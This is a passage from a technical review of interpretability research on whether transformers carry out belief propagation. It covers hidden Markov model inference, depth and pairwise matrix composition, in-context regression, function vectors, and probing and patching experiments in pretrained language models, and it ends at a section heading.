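Different beliefs can have the same entropy, as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) do, so Agarwal and colleagues also report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The two averages can't both be right, because the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence, which here is 0.0074. Either figure would still mean a close match.

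Agarwal and colleagues also draw the initial state distribution at random, but the header they describe contains only T and E. Suppose the two-state HMM starts in state 1 with probability 0.9, and a network without this information uses 0.5. After a first symbol of 1, the exact belief has an entropy of 0.18 bits and the network's has 0.72. Averaged over 20 positions, this one error would add 0.027 bits, hundreds of times the reported total. So the network presumably had the initial distribution in some form, perhaps because it was the same for every sequence.

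Agarwal and colleagues also relabelled the hidden states at random and found that the error hardly changed. They conclude that the computation doesn't depend on the labels. This is probably true, but it follows almost directly from the low error. Chafaï (2007) proves in *The Dirichlet Markov Ensemble* that this way of drawing transition tables makes every ordering of the rows or columns equally likely. A relabelled HMM is therefore as typical of the training data as the original, so a network that is accurate on nearly all HMMs drawn this way has to pass the test.

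### Longer sequences

The more demanding test used sequences longer than any in training. The average error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50, and five networks with different random initialisations gave very similar results. These errors are still small, but they grow fastest, proportionally, just after the training length. The error at 30 symbols is 167 times the error at 20, while the error at 50 is only slightly more than double the error at 30.

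The network's success is surprising because its learned absolute position embeddings assign a separate vector to each position, and training on 20 symbols would normally leave the vectors for later positions at their random starting values. A decoder can partly infer the order of symbols without position vectors, because each position can't attend to later ones. Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether this network does.

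A version without attention in the top two layers had about 21 times the error of the full network at 20 symbols, but this was still very accurate, at roughly 0.0016 bits. At 50 symbols its error was 1.79 bits. The feed-forward baseline, which never learned the task, had an error of only about 0.4 bits, so the version without late attention was probably making confident but wrong predictions.

The figure of 1.79 bits can't be an average over all 50 positions. In a decoder, the first 20 predictions don't depend on later symbols and would stay accurate, so the other 30 would have to be wrong by 2.98 bits on average, but the largest possible error for five outcomes is 2.32 bits. Perhaps the average covers only the later positions. Either way, the late attention layers matter most for sequences longer than those in training. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that late attention keeps the repeated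 belief updates stable, but it may instead help the network process unfamiliar position vectors.

### Other architectures

The feed-forward network had about the same error at every position, including those within the training length. Agarwal and colleagues also trained two recurrent networks, whose running state has a fixed size. An LSTM, the older design, learned the bijection task but failed on the HMMs. Mamba, the newer design, succeeded on the HMMs, with an error of 0.024 bits compared with 0.049 for the transformer.

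In a further task, associative recall, each model was given 16 pairs of items and then had to produce the partner of one item. The transformer answered correctly every time, Mamba 97.8% of the time and the LSTM 0.5%, which is about chance with 256 possible answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain these results by which of three abilities each model has: gathering evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and finding a past item by its content. They argue that the transformer has all three, Mamba has the first two and the LSTM has only the first.

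The result that matters most for the BP hypothesis is that Mamba also tracks HMMs well. Each Mamba layer carries information along the whole sequence, symbol by symbol, so Mamba doesn't need to use its layers as rounds of message passing. Accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence of message passing across layers. Mamba also showed the clearest trace of the hidden states, with the activations in its last layer forming five clusters, one for each state.

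The LSTM's failure shows that recurrence isn't enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to the LSTM's gates, which control what the state keeps but depend only on the previous state and the current symbol. The LSTM may also fail because it must hold both tables in its state while it updates the belief, whereas a transformer can look back at the header from any position.

The ranking of Mamba and the transformer is less certain. The transformer's error in this comparison is 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported in the length experiments, although Agarwal and colleagues give nearly the same size for the transformers in both. If the smaller figure is right, Mamba's error is 320 times the transformer's.

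### What the layers do

Most of the evidence about individual layers comes from the bijection network. Removing any one of its six layers raised the error more than tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues state this conclusion for both tasks but show measurements only for bijections. In the first layer, one attention head mattered far more than the others. The keys for different inputs in that layer were nearly at right angles, which makes it easy for attention to pick out a particular input. Attention was spread widely in the first layer and concentrated on the remaining possibilities in the last.

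Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as elimination in stages, with each layer ruling out more hypotheses. The sharpening of attention fits that interpretation. The removal experiment is weaker evidence, because later layers are trained to work with the output of earlier ones, so removing a layer can disrupt them whatever that layer was computing. A network could use all six layers for a problem that one layer could solve.

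Another experiment tried to separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward blocks. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the exact posterior entropy from the residual stream just before a block, then applied the same probe just after it. They report that feed-forward blocks reduced the probe's error most, and infer that these blocks do most of the numerical update while attention routes information. This is plausible, because multiplying a belief by a likelihood is a non-linear operation at a single position. But they don't say which task the result comes from, and they contradict themselves on whether a positive change means improvement.

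The choice of entropy as the probe's target is a bigger problem. In the bijection task, the exact entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so a probe could predict it from position alone, even in a network that had not eliminated any hypotheses. The finding that attention outputs in the bijection network lie along a smooth curve ordered by entropy has the same problem, because the curve is also ordered by position. In the HMM task, entropy does depend on the symbols, but very different beliefs can have the same entropy. A better test would probe the HMM network for the belief itself, layer by layer, as Shai and colleagues did for Mess3.

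### Why nine layers cannot run the recursion

Agarwal and colleagues designed the long sequences to distinguish a recursive algorithm that works at any position from a computation tied to the training length, and they take the small errors as evidence of the recursive algorithm. The network may well have learned a rule that works at any position, but it can't be applying the forward recursion at one step per layer, because nine layers could then process at most nine symbols, even if reading the header took no layers.

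Handling several steps per layer doesn't easily solve this. At six steps per layer, nine layers would cover 54 symbols. But Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that the width a layer needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it handles, unless the layer exploits the structure of the process. With five kinds of symbol, there are 15,625 possible six-symbol sequences, and the feed-forward blocks here have only 1,024 hidden units.

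### Combining updates in pairs

One way out is to multiply the forward recursion's matrices in pairs, which gives the same product as multiplying them in order. The matrix for a symbol y combines the transition with the evidence from y:

$$(M_y)_{ij}=T_{ij}\,E_j(y)$$

With beliefs written as row vectors, the belief after 50 symbols is

$$b_{50}\propto b_0\,M_{y_1}M_{y_2}\cdots M_{y_{50}}$$

*Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models* (Hassan, Särkkä and García-Fernández, 2021) regroups this product to run HMM inference on parallel hardware in a number of stages that grows logarithmically with sequence length.

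In the two-state HMM, the matrix for the symbol 1 and its square are

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.02\\0.08&0.18\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_1^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.520&0.018\\0.072&0.034\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) by the square gives (0.296, 0.026), or 0.919 in state 1 after rescaling, as before. Squaring again covers four 1s and gives a belief of 0.962 in state 1, so the probability of another 1 is 0.722. This method reaches that belief in two steps instead of the four that the forward recursion needs.

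A transformer could do the same at every position. Each position first builds the matrix for its own symbol from the header. In the next layer, it reads the matrix one position back and multiplies it with its own, so the product covers two symbols. It then reads two positions back, then four, and so on. Six such layers cover 64 symbols, and reading the header takes one more, for a total of seven. Hassan and colleagues' procedure goes up a binary tree and back down, which saves multiplications but takes about twelve stages for 50 symbols, too many for nine layers. Each position has to store 25 numbers instead of the five in a belief, and each stage takes 125 multiplications per position, which the feed-forward blocks would have to approximate.

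Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for finite automata, machines whose next state depends only on the current state and the current input. A transformer can track any automaton over T inputs with a number of layers proportional to log T. It composes the inputs' effects on the state rather than tracking the state itself. Many automata need fewer layers. For example, one layer can track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by counting them with attention and checking whether the count is odd. The theorem covers deterministic machines, so it doesn't directly apply to an HMM, whose updates are matrices of probabilities.

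Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training produces shallow solutions for a wide variety of automata, but these solutions often failed on sequences longer than those in training. Agarwal and colleagues' network did much better on longer sequences, but its accuracy dropped suddenly after 20 symbols, which suggests some of the same brittleness. It is uncertain whether training would find the pairwise method. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which studies the related task of multiplying a sequence of group elements, leaves open when training favours a pairwise method over a step-by-step one or some other shortcut.

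### Forgetting the distant past

Alternatively, the network may not need all 50 symbols, because old evidence fades. The second-largest eigenvalue of the transition table sets the rate of fading, and is 0.8 in the two-state HMM. Chafaï studied transition tables drawn the same way as Agarwal and colleagues' tables, and conjectured that this eigenvalue is close to 1/√n in size when the number of states, n, is large. For five states, the formula is only a rough guide, and it gives 0.45. At that rate, a difference between two beliefs would shrink to about 0.0007 of its original size after nine transitions, even without new evidence.

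Informative symbols also make old ones unnecessary. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, prove this under an assumption called observability, which requires different beliefs about the state to produce noticeably different predictions for the symbol. If the difference between the predictions is always at least γ times the difference between the beliefs, then a predictor can get within ε of the exact distribution, on average, by using a window of about

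$$L\sim\frac{\log(d/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^{4}}$$

recent symbols. Here d is the rank of the transition table, which is at most the number of states. This applies even if the state never changes, because enough recent symbols reveal it. The formula omits a constant factor, so it says little about the length of the window in a particular case.

A windowed predictor also explains the results on longer sequences more simply than a recursion does. If only the last nine or so symbols matter, predicting at step 50 is the same kind of problem as predicting at step 20. A network that had learned to use a window would only have to find the recent symbols at unfamiliar positions. Even strict BP could be very accurate here, since nine rounds use the last nine symbols. The first attention layer could instead gather them all at once, as in the Mess3 networks.

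Trained transformers learn to predict from a finite window of recent symbols when that works well enough. In Dai and colleagues' small transformer for a single HMM, the learned output weights came closer to those of the best finite-window predictor as the window grew, until the window reached about six symbols. Hao and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on a mixture of HMMs and used probes to identify earlier symbols from its activations. More distant symbols were harder to identify and were most readable in higher layers. This fits any method that draws on evidence from further back at each successive layer, including strict BP and the pairwise method.

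The failure of the version without late attention probably has more to do with unfamiliar positions than with the number of rounds. Its seven layers with attention are enough for the pairwise method to cover 50 symbols, so pairwise combination doesn't explain the failure. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, because a window of seven symbols would work as well at step 50 as at step 20.

### Telling the two explanations apart

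A first test, which needs no new training, is to sort the test HMMs by their second eigenvalue and compare the errors at 20 symbols, where every position is familiar from training. With an eigenvalue of 0.8, about 13% of an old difference in the hidden-state distribution survives nine transitions, compared with less than 0.1% with 0.45. A windowed predictor should therefore be clearly worse on HMMs that forget slowly, especially those with uninformative symbols, while the pairwise method should remain accurate. The average error won't reveal this if such HMMs are rare enough.

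A stronger test would use HMMs in which a single old symbol still affects the prediction. Suppose two hidden states switch with probability 0.001 at each step. Each state emits a neutral symbol N with probability 0.8, and otherwise the first state emits A and the second emits B. After one A followed by 49 Ns, the exact probability that the next symbol is A is 0.19. A predictor that uses only the last nine symbols gives 0.10.

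This process is very unlike the random HMMs in training, so an existing network might fail on it for that reason alone. Researchers would have to train new networks on many slowly forgetting HMMs. They should also vary the depth, since strict BP and the pairwise method make very different predictions about how many symbols can affect the output:

| Layers of updating | Strict BP | Pairwise method |
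|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 |
| 9 | 9 | 512 |

A network might still pass by attending directly to the last A or B, which takes one attention layer at any distance. Activation patching could detect this. In the pairwise method, after three rounds of combination, the vector eight positions back summarises eight symbols that the current position's vector doesn't yet include. Replacing it with the vector from another sequence should change the prediction exactly as if those eight symbols had been different. If an earlier layer had already retrieved the necessary symbols, the replacement would have no effect.

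## Regression on examples that share one hidden variable

In an HMM the hidden state keeps changing, so evidence has to travel along a chain. Most studies of in-context learning use a simpler set-up, where the prompt gives several examples of one task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The hidden variable is the task, which stays the same throughout the prompt. Given the task, the examples are independent. In regression, each example is a list of numbers x with an answer y, and the hidden variable θ is the rule that links them.

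### One round is enough on a star

The factor graph of such a prompt is a star, with θ at the centre and one arm for each example. Example z_j sends the centre a single message, the probability of that example under each possible θ. The belief at the centre is then

$$b(\theta)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{N}p(z_j\mid\theta)$$

Each example's only neighbour is the hidden variable, so its message never changes and further rounds don't change the belief. As on the star for Mess3, one attention layer can combine the messages by adding their logarithms, provided the vectors are wide enough to hold them. A feed-forward block can then turn the posterior into a prediction for the unanswered example (the query). Strict BP therefore predicts that extra layers won't help on this kind of data, except for any the network needs to prepare the messages.

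Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a circuit of this kind. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the ten states are visible and the hidden variable is which chain produced the sequence. The log probability of a sequence under a chain is a sum with one term per transition, so the graph is a star with an arm for each pair of neighbouring states. When the set of chains was small enough to memorise, the trained network computed

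$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

The first layer encodes each pair of states as a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into φ, which represents the posterior over chains, and the last feed-forward block ψ combines φ with the current state to predict the next one. When Gibson and colleagues replaced the φ from a sequence produced by chain A with the φ from a sequence produced by chain B, the network predicted with B's transition probabilities.

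This is the strongest kind of evidence, because it shows that the network uses the pooled quantity. But a long sequence identifies its chain almost with certainty, so the patch mostly replaces one near-certain belief with another. Patching in the average from a short, ambiguous sequence would test whether the network also uses intermediate probabilities.

With more than about 94 chains, the networks first learned a different method, which looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains, memorisation never replaces this method. The look-up method also pools the context in one step, but it estimates the transition probabilities directly instead of inferring which known chain is present.

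### Averaging over hidden links

The shared hidden variable can be a graph. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated sequences in which each symbol depends on one earlier symbol, its parent. The parents are the same for all sequences in a prompt but differ between prompts. The table π, which gives the probability of a symbol given its parent, never changes, so the network can store it in its weights.

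The posterior probability that position h has parent h′, after L example sequences, is

$$P\big(\mathrm{pa}(h)=h'\mid x^{1:L}\big)=\frac{\exp\sum_{l}\log\pi(x^l_h\mid x^l_{h'})}{\sum_{h''<h}\exp\sum_{l}\log\pi(x^l_h\mid x^l_{h''})}$$

This is again BP on a star, with one log message per sequence, and it has exactly the form of attention weights. Wei and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer in which the first layer's heads copy the symbols at the same position in each example, and the second layer's attention scores are the sums of log π. An attention weight is then the belief that one position depends on another, as in Wu and Tu's model of syntax, except that here the belief is the exact posterior rather than a mean-field approximation.

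Suppose a symbol is either 1 or 2 and copies its parent with probability 0.9. The third symbol's parent is either the first or the second symbol. The examples are 1, 2, 1 and 1, 1, 1. The first example favours the first symbol as parent by nine to one, and the second favours neither, so the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If a new sequence starts with 1, 2, the exact probability that the third symbol is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This average over possible structures is called Bayesian model averaging.

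The construction gives 0.853 instead, because its last layer averages log probabilities before applying the softmax. The two answers agree once the examples leave no uncertainty about the parent, so Wei and colleagues prove that the prediction is exact only in the limit of many examples.

Training produced nearly the same solution. In the simplified transformers that Wei and colleagues analysed, the learned attention matrix matched log π to within 0.05 on their measure, after they removed differences that can't affect the attention weights. The networks' error in identifying parents approached that of the exact posterior but stayed above it. Standard transformers with feed-forward blocks developed the same attention patterns.

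The match is weaker when the symbols are continuous vectors. The exact log probability then includes the squared length of the candidate parent, which a product of one query and one key can't produce in this architecture. The trained networks were noticeably worse than the exact posterior with few examples, but close to it with about 20.

### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a pooled summary of the task in pretrained language models too. They gave models prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the increase. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the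 task's function vector.

Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. The tests included only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so the function vector seems to trigger a computation that later layers carry out.

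On a star graph, the summary should be a sum of separate contributions from the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. They obtained a vector for each example by blocking the last position's attention to all the other examples, then fitted the full function vector as a weighted sum of these vectors. The average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the full vector was at least 0.925, and the weighted sums had most of the full vectors' effect on the output.

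The attention weights fit BP less well. An example such as "put → put" is ambiguous because it fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In one test, three of ten examples were unambiguous. When Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from attending to one another, those three received 32% of the attention, close to the 30% of an equal share. With normal attention between examples, they received 61%. BP also gives an ambiguous example less influence, since its message hardly distinguishes the tasks, but in a star-shaped graph that message can't depend on the other examples.

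A function vector mixes the task with the form of the answer, so it is not purely a belief about the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that two vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one case they tried to make a Llama model give the opposite of "salty". A vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words instead, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

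### A limited number of measurements

If one round of pooling is enough, depth needs another justification. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *Adaptive inference and function vectors in deep transformers*, proposed one in June and developed it in a November revision, *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*. (The June abstract calls the transformer a "mean-field interacting system". This appears to mean that tokens interact through an average, as in physics, and not that the network runs mean-field inference.)

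Their theory limits how much each layer can pool. In their regression task, the answer y is the dot product of x with a hidden vector θ, and the examples reveal θ only with some noise ξ, of standard deviation τ in every coordinate. For any direction w, averaging over the examples gives

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(w\cdot x_j)\,y_j\approx w\cdot(\theta+\xi)$$

because the entries of x are independent and have variance 1. One pooled number is therefore a noisy measurement of θ along w, and the attention keys set w. A layer with room for every coordinate of θ would learn all there is to know at once. Raj and Reddy allow only d numbers per layer, or M = dL over L layers.

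The function vector in this theory is the list of all the numbers pooled so far. A feed-forward block uses this list to compute the directions for the next layer. Each measurement in a deep network can therefore depend on earlier ones, whereas a one-layer network must fix all M in advance. Whether adapting the measurements helps depends on the prior distribution of θ.

### Why a Gaussian prior makes depth useless

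Suppose θ has a Gaussian prior with covariance C₀, and let the rows of a matrix A be the directions measured so far. The remaining uncertainty about θ is

$$C=C_0-C_0A^{\top}\big[A(C_0+\tau^2I)A^{\top}\big]^{-1}AC_0$$

The measured values don't appear in this formula. For example, let θ have two independent coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and let the noise have variance 1. Measuring the first coordinate reduces its variance from 4 to 4 − 16/5 = 0.8, whether the result is 0 or 10, so the second coordinate, with variance 1, is the best to measure next in either case.

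The values change the estimate of θ but not which direction is best to use next, so a network can fix every direction in advance without loss. The best M directions are those in which θ varies most under the prior.

### Searching a tree

Raj and Reddy also used a prior shaped like a binary tree. Each possible θ corresponds to a path from the root to a leaf, and θ has one coordinate for every node above the leaves. Coordinates off the path are zero. For each coordinate on the path, the sign depends on which way the path turns at that node, and the magnitude shrinks by a factor of √α at each level.

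With three levels and α = 0.5, there are eight candidates and seven coordinates. The three non-zero coordinates have sizes 0.756, 0.535 and 0.378. A three-layer network that pools one number per layer can search as follows:

1. The first layer measures the root's coordinate. A positive value means the path goes right, which leaves four candidates.
2. The second layer measures the coordinate of the root's right child. A negative value means the path then goes left, which leaves two.
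3. The third layer measures the coordinate of the node just reached, and its sign leaves one.

Without noise, this search would have no advantage. A one-layer network could measure the root's coordinate, the sum of the two coordinates on the second level, and the sum of the four on the third. Only one coordinate on each level is non-zero, so each sum has the same sign as the coordinate the search would measure.

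Noise makes the fixed plan less reliable than the search, because a sum of four coordinates contains the noise of all four. If τ is 0.2, the third-level sum is still ±0.378, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Its sign is wrong 17% of the time, compared with 3% for the single coordinate. The search finds all three turns with probability 0.97, and the fixed plan finds them with probability 0.80.

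The gap between a fixed plan and the search widens in deeper trees. The experiments used eight levels, so there were 256 candidates and 255 coordinates, with α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. Raj and Reddy estimate that noise hides the turns beyond level 2.8 when a fixed plan sums each level, but only those beyond level 5.6 when the search is used. θ has a total variance of 1, and with eight measurements the expected squared error is roughly 0.10 for this fixed plan and 0.02 for the search. A linear method that measures the eight directions of greatest variance has a larger error, 0.18, because it uses most of its measurements on separate nodes in the same few levels.

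### What the trained networks did

Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of transformer with linear attention, which omits the softmax. All three could pool M numbers in total.

| Network | Gaussian prior | Tree prior |
|---|---|---|
| M layers, one number each, with feed-forward blocks | Same error as the others | Better than the best fixed plan found, worse than the search |
| One layer, M numbers, with feed-forward blocks | Same | Matches the best fixed plan found |
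| One layer, M numbers, no feed-forward blocks | Same | Matches the linear method |

The theory predicted this pattern, including that the deep network outperforms the shallow one beyond about three measurements. Ordinary linear attention and softmax attention, with each head again limited to a single number, gave higher errors but showed the same difference between deep and shallow networks.

The best fixed plan came from a numerical search over a limited set of directions, so a better one might exist. But the one-layer network could use any directions and reached about the same error. The deep network also had more feed-forward blocks than the shallow one, which could have given it an unrelated advantage. This is unlikely to explain the result, because a shallow network that matches the best fixed plan is limited by how little information it has about θ, and extra processing can't add any.

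The deep networks evidently learned an adaptive method, but they still performed worse than the search, which is only a simple heuristic that reads one sign at a time. Doubling the number of examples to 1,024 and enlarging the feed-forward blocks made no meaningful difference.

### Swapping the measurements

Raj and Reddy patched keys to test how the deep network achieved its lower error. They ran an eight-layer network on a context from one leaf (the donor) and saved the keys, which determine what each layer measures. They then ran it on a context from another leaf (the target), but used the donor's keys from a chosen layer onwards.

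In the small tree, suppose the target's path goes right at every level. If the donor's path starts by going left, its keys should make the second layer measure the left child's coordinate, which is zero for the target and gives no information about the remaining turns. If the donor's path differs only at the last turn, both contexts require the same three measurements, so swapping the keys should not make the prediction worse.

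The trained network behaved this way. Its error was large when the donor's path diverged early and the donor's keys were patched in at an early layer. The error hardly changed when the two leaves were close together or the keys were patched in at a late layer. Keys from a second context with the same leaf had no effect, so the disruption doesn't come from patching itself. Raj and Reddy found the same pattern in an ordinary linear-attention transformer.

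A network with a fixed plan would have shown little or no change for any donor. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that what the later layers measure depends on the context, and that the prediction relies on this dependence. But the experiment doesn't alter the function vector itself, so it doesn't directly test whether the stored numbers control the search. One direct test would be to change the sign of the first pooled number, which should send the later layers down the wrong half of the tree.

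### How this differs from belief propagation

The adaptive network and BP both refine a belief as depth increases, and the network's belief moves from coarse distinctions to fine ones, which fits the loosest form of the hypothesis. But their messages differ. In BP, the message from an example gives the probability of that example under every θ and does not depend on the other examples. An example in the adaptive network instead contributes one number per layer, and that number depends on the earlier contributions of all the examples.

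Earlier results can shape later messages here without causing the double counting that BP's exclusion rule prevents, provided the network keeps track of which direction each number measures. Measuring the same direction twice gives the same number with the same noise, so the repetition doesn't increase confidence under exact inference.

Unlike standard BP, the adaptive search chooses what to measure, so it is closer to twenty questions or sequential experimental design. It is useful when the examples contain more relevant information about the hidden variable than one layer can pool. But a vector with a few thousand entries could hold all 255 coordinates of Raj and Reddy's tree after a single round of pooling, which would make the search unnecessary.

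## Tests in pretrained language models and natural-looking text

Researchers trained and tested most of the networks discussed so far on the same kind of data. A pretrained language model learned from ordinary text, so when its prompt contains symbols from an HMM, it would have to estimate the HMM's tables from those symbols before it could run BP. Nothing in the prompt indicates that an HMM produced the symbols.

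### Predicting an HMM with unknown tables

Dai and colleagues gave such prompts to 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their HMMs had four hidden states and two, four or eight symbols. Combining these three symbol counts with five levels of randomness for the transitions and five for the emissions gave 75 configurations. For each configuration they generated 4,096 sequences and recorded the models' predictions after 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 4,096 symbols. They kept only the probabilities of valid symbols and rescaled these to sum to one.

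As the context grew, the predictions generally approached those of the forward recursion with the true tables. The Qwen models did this most consistently. Llama 3.1 8B suddenly got worse at 4,096 symbols, and the OLMo models did from about 1,000. Most models also failed on the easiest configuration, in which one symbol repeats forever. Dai and colleagues suspect this failure comes from training on natural language.

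*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found similar convergence on 234 HMMs with up to 64 states. It compared the models with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable path of hidden states. Predictions from one path aren't quite optimal. In the two-state HMM, for example, treating state 1 as certain after two 1s gives another 1 a probability of 0.74 instead of the optimal 0.701.

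The 2025 study also used real data. With more than 1,000 trials in the prompt, a language model predicted 86.2% of mice's choices in a visual task, compared with 82.2% for an HMM that neuroscientists had designed for such data. It did much worse than a specialised model on data from rats that were still learning their task.

### The candidate algorithms

To find out how the models predict, Dai and colleagues compared them with several algorithms. One, the BP oracle, runs the forward recursion with the true tables. The others have to learn from the prompt, as the models do.

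Baum–Welch, the classical method for fitting an HMM, uses BP. It starts with random tables and passes messages forwards and backwards along the chain to compute a belief about every hidden state. It then re-estimates the tables from these beliefs, and repeats both steps until the tables stop changing. The forward recursion can then use the fitted tables to predict the next symbol.

Spectral methods avoid this loop. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2008) introduced the standard one, which builds a matrix (an operator) for every symbol from the frequencies of short strings. *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning* (2014) describes these operators as transformed versions of the matrices that one would build from the HMM's own tables. When there are as many symbols as hidden states, the running state can simply be the current prediction for the next symbol. Let P₂ hold the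 frequencies of pairs, with the earlier symbol as the column and the later one as the row, and let P₃(o) hold the frequencies of triples with o in the middle. The operator is then

$$B_o=P_3(o)\,P_2^{-1}$$

A long sequence from the two-state HMM gives

$$P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.322&0.178\\0.178&0.322\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_3(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0.226&0.096\\0.096&0.082\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.772&-0.128\\0.228&0.128\end{pmatrix}$$

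Before any symbols arrive, the prediction is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying it by B₁ and rescaling gives a probability of 0.644 for another 1, and repeating the step gives 0.701. The forward recursion gives the same values, although this method never estimated the transition or emission tables. B₁ has a negative entry, so it isn't a table of probabilities, and errors in the frequencies can produce impossible predictions. Dai and colleagues estimate in the 2025 study that the method needs about 512 symbols for an HMM with eight states and eight symbols.

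Finite-window predictors again come in a linear and a non-linear version. The linear version fits its weights by gradient descent or by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). With ridge regression, the non-linear version becomes a look-up table that records what followed each combination of n symbols earlier in the prompt.

Dai and colleagues prove that the exact prediction is a linear function of the combination formed by the last n symbols. But the matrix in the proof contains the belief from before the window, so it changes with the older history. A predictor with fixed weights lacks that belief and is optimal only if the older symbols no longer affect the exact prediction.

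### Why no candidate fits everywhere

Each algorithm improves with context in its own way:

| Algorithm | Given in advance | Behaviour compared with the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forward recursion | True tables | The models approach it as the context grows |
| Baum–Welch | Number of hidden states | Much better on short contexts |
| Spectral | Number of hidden states | Accuracy tends to dip first, then improves on long contexts |
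| Linear window | Window length | Improves steadily, as the models do, except when it learns by gradient descent on squared error |
| Non-linear window | Window length | Improves steadily, as the models do |

The spectral and window methods each resemble the models on some HMMs and at some context lengths, but none does so in every case. In an HMM that forgets slowly and has noisy symbols, the models matched the accuracy of the linear window predictor by 64 symbols, while the spectral method and a predictor that uses only the last symbol were still less accurate after 4,096. In an HMM that forgets quickly, all three methods learned to predict about as well as the forward recursion.

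Dai and colleagues rule out only Baum–Welch, because it predicts well from very short contexts while the models improve gradually. The comparison depends partly on how one runs Baum–Welch. In the 2025 study, the same group found that it converged slowly and often unreliably, but in 2026 they gave it ten random starts for each prediction.

The results also don't rule out Bayesian inference with unknown tables, because none of the candidates worked this way. Such a predictor would average over all the HMMs that could have produced the context, whereas Baum–Welch settles on one set of tables. For example, after a coin lands heads four times in a row, the best-fitting bias predicts another head with certainty, but averaging over all biases, treated as equally likely beforehand, gives a probability of 5/6. A predictor that starts with a wide range of possible tables will learn gradually, as the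 language models do.

Average accuracy separates window predictors from exact ones poorly, and a theorem in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) explains why. For an HMM with n hidden states, the best predictor with a window of ℓ symbols has an average Kullback–Leibler error of at most (log n)/ℓ, which is 0.014 nats for four states and a window of 100. The bound holds even if the HMM's early states affect its later ones indefinitely. When a window predictor does badly, the next symbol is surprising and reveals something about the older history, and that information is then inside the window. Exact and window predictors can still differ a lot on particular sequences, but an average over thousands of positions hides this.

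### Reading and replacing beliefs in Qwen

Dai and colleagues then examined the internal vectors of Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and uses a 2,048-entry vector at each position. For every HMM, they recorded the vectors at each layer and computed the state that each candidate algorithm would hold at the same point. For the forward recursion, this is the exact belief over the hidden states.

Their probe has two stages. The first finds the k directions in which a layer's activations vary most and discards the rest. The second fits a linear map from these k coordinates to the algorithm's state. If x is the activation vector and x̄ its average, the probe's reading is

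$$\hat r=M\,U^{\top}(x-\bar x)+c$$

where U holds the k directions, and M and c come from the fit. Keeping few directions makes it harder for the probe to pick up faint traces that the model may not use.

For the patching tests they chose 1,024 pairs of sequences whose states have different most probable values. They ran the model on one sequence and changed its activations at one layer and position, using a second sequence as the donor. They made three kinds of change:

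1. The full patch replaces the whole vector with the donor's.
2. The subspace patch replaces only the part that lies in the k main directions.
3. The probe-inverse patch makes the smallest change that causes the probe to read the donor's state. This change is U M⁺(r_donor − r̂), where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M.

A patch counts as successful if the model's most likely next symbol becomes the one that the donor's state implies.

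On an HMM with three states, a linear map using 243 directions could recover the exact belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, counting from 0. With nine directions, it did well only in the early and late layers. As a control, Dai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs before fitting. This broke the link between activations and beliefs, so a probe that still succeeded would have been fitting noise.

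That control doesn't show that the model had computed the belief. They fitted a new probe for every HMM, using beliefs calculated from its true tables, so the probe itself could learn what the tables imply. If the first layers had only copied the last few symbols, a linear map could turn those into a good approximation of the belief. This would also explain why the belief becomes readable so early. Under strict BP, two layers can bring in evidence from only two positions back. In this HMM the second eigenvalue is 0.75, so 42% of an earlier difference in belief survives three transitions.

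### Readable beliefs that the output ignores

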